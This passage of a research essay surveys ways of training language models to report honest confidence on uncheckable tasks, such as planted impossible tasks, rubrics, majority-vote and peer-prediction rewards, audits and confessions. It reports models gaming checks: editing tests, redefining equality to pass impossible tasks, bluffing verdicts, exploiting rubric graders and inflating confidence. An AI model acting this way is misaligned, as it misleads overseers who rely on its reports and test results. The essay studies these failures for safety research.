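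Employers face the same problem with a human resolver who makes mistakes, and an employer who knows the error rates can work back to the adviser's belief. This method hardly helps when a grader accepts 90% of failures and 95% of successes. A model with a chance of success p should then report 0.90 + 0.05p, so its report always falls between 90% and 95%. If training makes failures slightly more convincing and the grader starts accepting 92% of them, the best report for a model with a 60% chance of success rises from 93% to 93.8%. A developer still using the old error rates would translate that into a 76% chance of success.

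Training is likely to push the model toward getting more of its failures accepted. Raising the true success rate from 60% to 70% would increase the acceptance rate by only 0.5 percentage points. Getting the grader to accept 92% of failures instead of 90% would increase it by 0.8 points, and may be much easier.

The safeguards for checkable tasks don't fix this problem. Tan and colleagues worked out which confidence rewards keep a model from failing on purpose, but they assume that every question has a well-defined set of correct answers. Developers have five main alternatives, and each makes the model's confidence refer to something slightly different.

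### Train on checkable tasks and hope it carries over

A developer can reward a model for accurate confidence estimates using only checkable tasks, such as arithmetic and trivia, then ask how confident it is in a research plan. The reward makes the model's stated confidence match its chance of being right in the subjects it was trained on. The reliability of its confidence in a research plan depends on how well this calibration transfers.

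The experiment by Damani and colleagues gives some hope, because their reward roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy in subjects the model wasn't trained on. They also tried training a second model to judge the answers of the first, which they left unchanged. On the training questions, the second model's confidence gap was 7 to 9 points, not much worse than the 3 points of the model that judged itself. In other subjects, the second model's gap was 24 to 33 points, compared with 21 for the model that judged itself. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model that both solves and judges can use the same internal information for both tasks, but they didn't test that explanation.

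Evidence is mixed on whether confidence estimation learned on some tasks transfers to others. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trained a separate program on a variety of multi-step agent tasks to estimate whether an agent had succeeded. On GAIA, a set of difficult assistant tasks left out of that training, the program's confidence gap was about 12 points, compared with 14 to 17 points for versions without the varied training. Transfer worked best between tasks that required similar thinking. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of confidence in models' internal activations. The signs it learned from one subject helped with similar questions, but not reliably across factual recall, logic and mathematics.

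Even successful training may teach a model less than it seems to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), agents mainly got better at telling which tasks they would complete, not which of several attempts at the same task had gone well. A developer could use such a model's confidence to decide which projects to give it, but would probably gain little by asking it for five research plans and choosing the one it was most confident in.

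The developer can't tell from the training figures whether calibration fails to carry over to other kinds of task. To find out, the developer has to leave whole kinds of task out of training, test the model on them, and measure how quickly the confidence gap grows as the tasks become less like arithmetic. The final tests should use long reports or plans that experts have already examined at length, presented so that the model can't tell that anyone knows the answer. None of the experiments above went that far, because their test tasks had answers that a program or a person could readily check.

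### Plant tasks whose answer the designer knows

A developer can also hide tasks with known answers among the uncheckable ones. Some of the hidden tasks can be impossible, so that the right response is to admit failure. This is the same difficulty check, except that the task's designer checks in advance.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, show how to make impossible tasks in bulk. They took two collections of programming problems and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the specification, for example by requiring a function to return 5 when it should return 4. In a second version, the tests required both 4 and 5. They told the models being tested to put the specification first and not to change the tests, so any program that passed had cheated.

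OpenAI's GPT-5, a leading model at the time, cheated on 76% of the large software tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of the small, self-contained problems with one altered value. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

ImpossibleBench measures cheating rather than training models not to cheat, but it shows that some models cheat much less when they have an acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The wording of the instructions also had a large effect on GPT-5, which cheated on the small problems with contradictory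 tests 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones.

The designer has to be right about which tasks are impossible. When *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the software tasks, it dropped 54 of the 348 tasks with one altered value and 66 of the 348 tasks with contradictory tests, because the alteration had broken the test file. A poorly designed reward could penalize a model for honestly reporting the broken file.

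A planted task can also be a question that lacks the information needed to answer it. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) mixed such questions into training and rewarded a small model for declining to answer them and for correctly explaining what was missing. Rewarding the explanation is useful because a model can't earn that reward by giving every question the same refusal.

### How much to pay for an admission

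The simplest reward gives 1 for success, 0 for an error, and a value c between the two for giving up. A model with a chance of success p averages a reward of p by trying, so it should give up when p is below c. In practice, training can fail badly to produce this behavior. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to solve mazes or retreat to a safe square. With c at 0.3 or more, standard methods soon led it to retreat every time. With c at 0.1, one of those methods led it to retreat almost never.

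Early in training, a model that solves only 20% of mazes does better by retreating, which earns 0.4, than by trying. It therefore learns to retreat every time, which leaves no successes to reinforce, and it never improves enough to make trying worthwhile. Arora and colleagues avoid this by maximising a weighted sum of the logarithm of the probability of success and the logarithm of the probability of avoiding an error. Since a logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, a rare success has a large effect on training.

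On a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% of answers and lowered the share of correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model mostly replaced wrong answers with "I don't know". But calculating the reward required a program that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The grader from the research example would give a polished failure 0.9 on average, so a model would give up only if the reward for giving up were higher than that, and it would then give up on nearly everything.

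Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a case in which a grader can check one verdict but not the other. A model is given a program and outputs a verdict of "correct" or "bug". A "bug" verdict must include an input that makes the program fail, which a computer can test. Nobody can confirm in the same way that a program has no bugs, so a "correct" verdict always earns a fixed reward, b. A working counterexample earns r.

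A model that calls a buggy program "correct" is bluffing, and it always earns a reward of b. An honest attempt to give a counterexample earns r only if the counterexample works, which happens with probability p, so honesty earns more on average when pr is greater than b. One model initially found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts. If b is 1 and r is 1.2, an honest attempt by that model earns 0.88 on average, and the model should learn to bluff. If r is 1.5, an honest attempt earns 1.10 on average, and the model should stay honest.

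The rule held up well in seven sets of experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. Whenever honesty earned more reward than bluffing at the start of a run, the final model did not bluff. Some runs slightly below the threshold also stayed honest, because practice made honest attempts succeed more often before bluffing replaced them. Runs just above the threshold bluffed more at first and then recovered, so a developer who looked only at the early results could have abandoned a reward that worked.

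A larger reward for honesty isn't always safer. When an honest attempt earned three times the reward of a bluff, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct and called about half of them buggy. When it earned twice the reward, they recognised correct programs about as well as before training. A developer therefore has to watch for false admissions of failure as well as bluffs, and needs some tasks known to be sound.

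### Using planted tasks to score confidence

Suppose 20% of the research tasks are planted, the model can't recognise them, and it succeeds at 60% of both kinds. Suppose also that the fallible grader passes 93% of its work on the other tasks. If the developer scores the model's confidence on every task, the model scores best by reporting 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 93%, or about 86%. If the developer scores confidence only on the planted tasks, the model scores best by reporting 60%, its actual success rate. The developer can still use the grader's verdicts to help reward the work itself, but should not use them to score confidence.

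Training on planted tasks makes the model honest about tasks that look like them. If half the planted tasks are impossible and very few real ones are, the model will learn to be too pessimistic about real work. If the planted tasks have a recognisable style, it can learn to be honest about those and claim 93% confidence on the rest. Altered tests are a particular risk, because a contradiction between two lines of code is much easier to spot than a research plan that won't work. A developer can check for this by having a different team write a new kind of planted task and comparing the model's honesty on the old and new kinds.

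### Grade the work by written criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "cites a source for each figure" or "considers a rival explanation". A second model checks the work of the model being trained against the list and adds up the points. Rubrics can be used when there is no outcome to check, but at best they train the model to report accurately whether its work has the listed features.

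Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, used a rubric to train forecasting agents without waiting for events. Without being told the outcome, a grader scores the agent's searches, treatment of evidence, inferences, probabilities and the accuracy of its notes. Each part has three criteria worth up to two points, but if the agent fabricates a fact or commits a similarly serious fault, its whole score becomes −1.

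Chai and colleagues chose a rubric partly because events took weeks or months to resolve, and partly because outcomes seemed a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. In 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions, agents were right about as often when their reasoning contained an error as when it didn't. They conclude that judging forecasts by outcomes can reward lucky guesses. The same result could mean that the errors they counted don't matter much to a forecast, in which case a rubric that penalises them would improve the written reasoning but do little for accuracy.

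The outcomes of later forecasts help decide between these readings. The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting models. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning methods. The notebook let an agent write down its findings and current probabilities, clear everything else from memory and continue.

| Agent | Before rubric training | After training with PPO | After training with GRPO |
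|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search agent | 0.198 | 0.197 | 0.179 |
| Agent taught to keep a notebook | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.176 |

The best agent beat several much larger models. On a separate set of 126 questions, it was right all 26 times that it gave one answer a probability above 90%. (A forecaster who is right 95% of the time would get all 26 right about one time in four.) But the same rubric and method, PPO, did not improve the ordinary agent, possibly because that agent received one score for a long piece of work, while the best agent received a score for each stretch between notes. The rubric can evidently help, but how much depends on details that have little to do with honesty.

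Chai and colleagues could discover this only because the outcomes of the events eventually became known. A developer who writes a rubric for research plans has no comparable table.

### How rubric rewards go wrong

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models recheck the grader's verdicts. One grader, GPT-4o-mini, was a cheap model of the kind developers often use. Before training, it wrongly credited about 10% of the medical criteria it checked. Among criteria for which the trained model had just begun to earn credit, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

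A grader's error rate before training therefore poorly predicts its error rate afterwards, because training steers the model toward answers the grader misjudges. GPT-4o-mini often gave credit to answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or were merely on the right topic. A stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake, but far fewer. In medicine, the share of its new credits that were wrong stayed between 15% and 21%.

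The rubric can fail even if the grader applies it well. After training with the stronger grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, equally capable judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's points were for including something, and under 9% were for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

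A criterion about confidence, such as "acknowledges uncertainty", also rewards an answer for including a certain kind of statement. A model can meet it by attaching the same disclaimer to every report, including those that are almost certainly right.

The clearest warning sign is a training reward that keeps rising after scores from a stronger or rubric-free judge stop improving. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign that requires no other judge. They showed the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. With the weak grader, this likelihood stopped rising at about the point where real progress ended, while the training reward kept rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to prevent the problem by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template earns reward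 less reliably. This may protect against memorised tricks, but it can't supply criteria missing from the original rubric.

### Reward the most common answer

A developer who doesn't have the correct answers can have the model attempt each question many times and reward the attempts that agree with the most common answer. If the model's stated confidence is scored the same way, the model scores best by reporting the chance that its answer matches the majority, rather than the chance that it is correct.

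Training a model on its own majority answers often improves accuracy, even though those answers add no information from outside the model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) attributes this to the way updates combine across a batch. Each training step adds up the updates from hundreds of questions, and a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in how the model answers it. Updates from wrong majority answers tend to point in unrelated directions and cancel out, while those from right answers reinforce each other. In one batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, and the combined update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

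Wilson and colleagues then deliberately corrupted correct labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random didn't change the direction of training, but training was ruined when they flipped the same share by a single rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect answers right. The grader in the research example resembles the second case because its mistakes all favour polish, so they won't cancel out in a larger batch.

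Random errors in the labels don't harm accuracy, but if the developer also scored the model's stated confidence against those labels, the errors would pull that confidence towards 50%, as a careless resolver's errors do.

Agreement is more dangerous when a model trains on the same questions repeatedly. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, found that each question settles on one answer, which they define as that answer reaching a probability of 95%. Luck in the first few rounds can decide between two close candidates. In the runs they continued for 300 steps, 1,792 questions settled, and none changed its answer afterwards. On hard questions the settled answer is often wrong, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as difficulty increases. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models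 beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes models that improved at first under this kind of training and then collapsed.

These results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues, who expect problems when errors are widely shared or when training returns to a question until its errors accumulate. Settling is bad for calibration in any case. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its answers agree perfectly, and a score based on agreement would reward it for reporting 100% confidence.

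To detect this, the developer needs outside answers to at least a sample of the questions, because measuring agreement more carefully can't expose it. The sample should especially include questions where the model's answers have stopped varying.

### Reward what one model's answer reveals about another's

Models can also check one another's work, but a carelessly designed reward teaches them to approve everything. *PROVE* (2026) analyses a game in which an agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict on another agent's work. If the other agent is right more than half the time, accepting its work without checking earns more on average than rejecting it without checking (6 points versus 4 if it is right 60% of the time). A penalty for accepting bad work can change that, but its size has to depend on how often the other agent is right, which shifts during training.

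*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* adapts peer prediction, described earlier for product ratings, to language models:

1. Several models answer the same question.
2. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that the second model would give the answer it gave.
3. The expert sees the first model's answer and estimates again.
4. The first model earns the logarithm of the second estimate minus the logarithm of the first.

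If the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, it scores ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. A misleading answer that lowers the estimate from 20% to 10% scores −0.69. The expert only has to estimate how much one answer changes the probability of another, not determine which is correct, so a weak model may be able to serve as the expert.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then tried to restore its accuracy with peer prediction, using an expert model about sixty times smaller. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy. It recovered less when a model fifty times larger than that expert judged the answers directly. In a related test, ordinary judges did worse than guessing when a deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

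These are the most promising results for agreement-based rewards, but the test conditions favoured the method. The answers came from four copies of one model, only one of which was instructed to deceive. The questions came from standard exams, so success could be measured against known answers. A good answer to an exam question also probably makes other good answers easier to predict, while a good research plan might not do the same for other good plans. The theory covers only the case where one model departs from honesty on its own, so it does not rule out collusion. Models from the same family could also make the same sincere mistake, and an answer that repeats a shared mistake predicts the others very well.

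### Audit a few cases or wait

An expert could spend a week checking a randomly chosen research plan, or the developer could wait to see whether a piece of code fails. As with human advisers, random audits create an incentive for the model to report its actual chance of passing an audit.

Audits are much more useful for detecting overconfidence than for training it away. Suppose the model in the original example claims a 93% chance of success on each task, and the developer audits ten of them. Three or more failures would occur only about 3% of the time if the claim were accurate, but about 83% of the time at the true success rate of 60%. So ten audits will probably expose the problem. But one of the forecasting models described earlier trained on 5,120 resolved questions, and auditing that many research plans at 20 hours each would take about 50 years of full-time work.

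An audit's accuracy depends on the auditors. If experts pass every success but miss half of the failures, the best-scoring report is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. That is closer than 93% to the true rate of 60%, but still too high. A developer can estimate how many faults the auditors miss by planting some in part of the work beforehand.

Waiting has similar limits. Code that hasn't failed after six months may be sound or may just have few users, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that wrote it. Most experiments with late outcomes are in forecasting, where short-term questions keep the wait manageable, and little direct evidence exists on training with audits. For now, late results are probably best used to test the other four methods.

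### Reward an honest report after the task

With all these methods, a model that admits failure may lose some of the reward for the task. OpenAI tried to remove this penalty for honesty by asking the model for a "confession", a separate report after its main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI rewards the confession for honesty, regardless of how well the model did the task. A model that cheats on a test can therefore admit it and still keep the reward it gained by cheating. The paper also reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

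The separation removes a reason to lie, but someone still has to judge whether the confession is true. Suppose the model fails, polishes the result and admits the failure. The grader from the research example would judge the work a success 90% of the time, and in those cases it would mark the honest confession as false. The model would therefore get more reward for its report by claiming success, even though its reward for the task no longer depends on what it admits.

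A confession can avoid this problem if it makes a fault easier to verify. A grader can check "the figure on page 12 comes from a different country" in a minute, whereas "this plan may not work" is too vague to check. A specific confession works like the counterexamples in the programming experiment, where the grader could confirm that a bug existed but not that none did. The same condition should apply: a specific admission must earn more reward, after allowing for the chance that it doesn't hold up, than a clean report that nobody can refute. If the reward is too large, the model may confess to imaginary faults or leave in a trivial one to report. When faults are hard to demonstrate, such as a poor choice of research question, reporting them still depends on honesty the model learned elsewhere.

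*Split Personality Training* proposes a different kind of separation, in which trainers put the honest reporter in a removable set of extra weights and switch them off while the model does its task. Training the reporter therefore can't affect how the model does the task, but the trainers still need examples where they know the truth.

### Will honesty generalise?

The best argument for expecting honesty to carry over is that models often seem to have the relevant information already. Before training a model, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple formula that identified the right answer to a logic puzzle from the model's internal activations. The formula still worked after training had taught the model to bluff. The model still represented the right answer, so teaching it to be honest might only require connecting its reports to what it already represents.

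In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found something similar in agents. From everyday stories with no cheating in them, they extracted a pattern of activity that tracks how badly a task is going. This activity rose in the turns before an agent cheated on difficult or impossible programming tasks. Since the pattern carried over from stories to programming, it might also carry over to research plans. *Split Personality Training* also describes an experiment in which models learned to admit mistakes on simple factual questions and then admitted to hidden objectives, which they had not practised doing.

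But the information may be patchy. In one of the three models that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues studied, the pattern distinguished cheating from honest success but not from honest failure. When they suppressed it strongly, the agent began to read failing tests as passing, so trying to make a model calmer could also make it worse at detecting its own mistakes. The failed transfer between recall, logic and mathematics is also evidence against a single internal measure of confidence that works in every domain. And a model may have no representation of a fault that it lacks the knowledge to recognise, even if it would report any fault it did recognise.

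Incentives raise a more serious objection. Suppose a developer trains a model on checkable tasks with accurate scores and on research tasks with the fallible grader. The model would earn the most reward by reporting 60% confidence on the checkable tasks and 93% on the research tasks. A capable model can probably distinguish the two, so this training would teach it not to generalise its calibration from one to the other. The experiments on transfer mostly avoid this problem by training only on checkable tasks, so their results may overstate how well calibration would transfer in a model trained on both.

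A developer can at least avoid rewarding the 93% directly, by never scoring confidence against a grader that polished failures can fool. An indirect incentive remains if the grader prefers reports that sound sure, as the people who took advice in the laboratory did, because the reward for the work itself will still train the model to sound sure. The developer could hide statements of confidence from the grader and score them separately on planted or audited tasks. Removing the confident tone from the rest of a report is harder.
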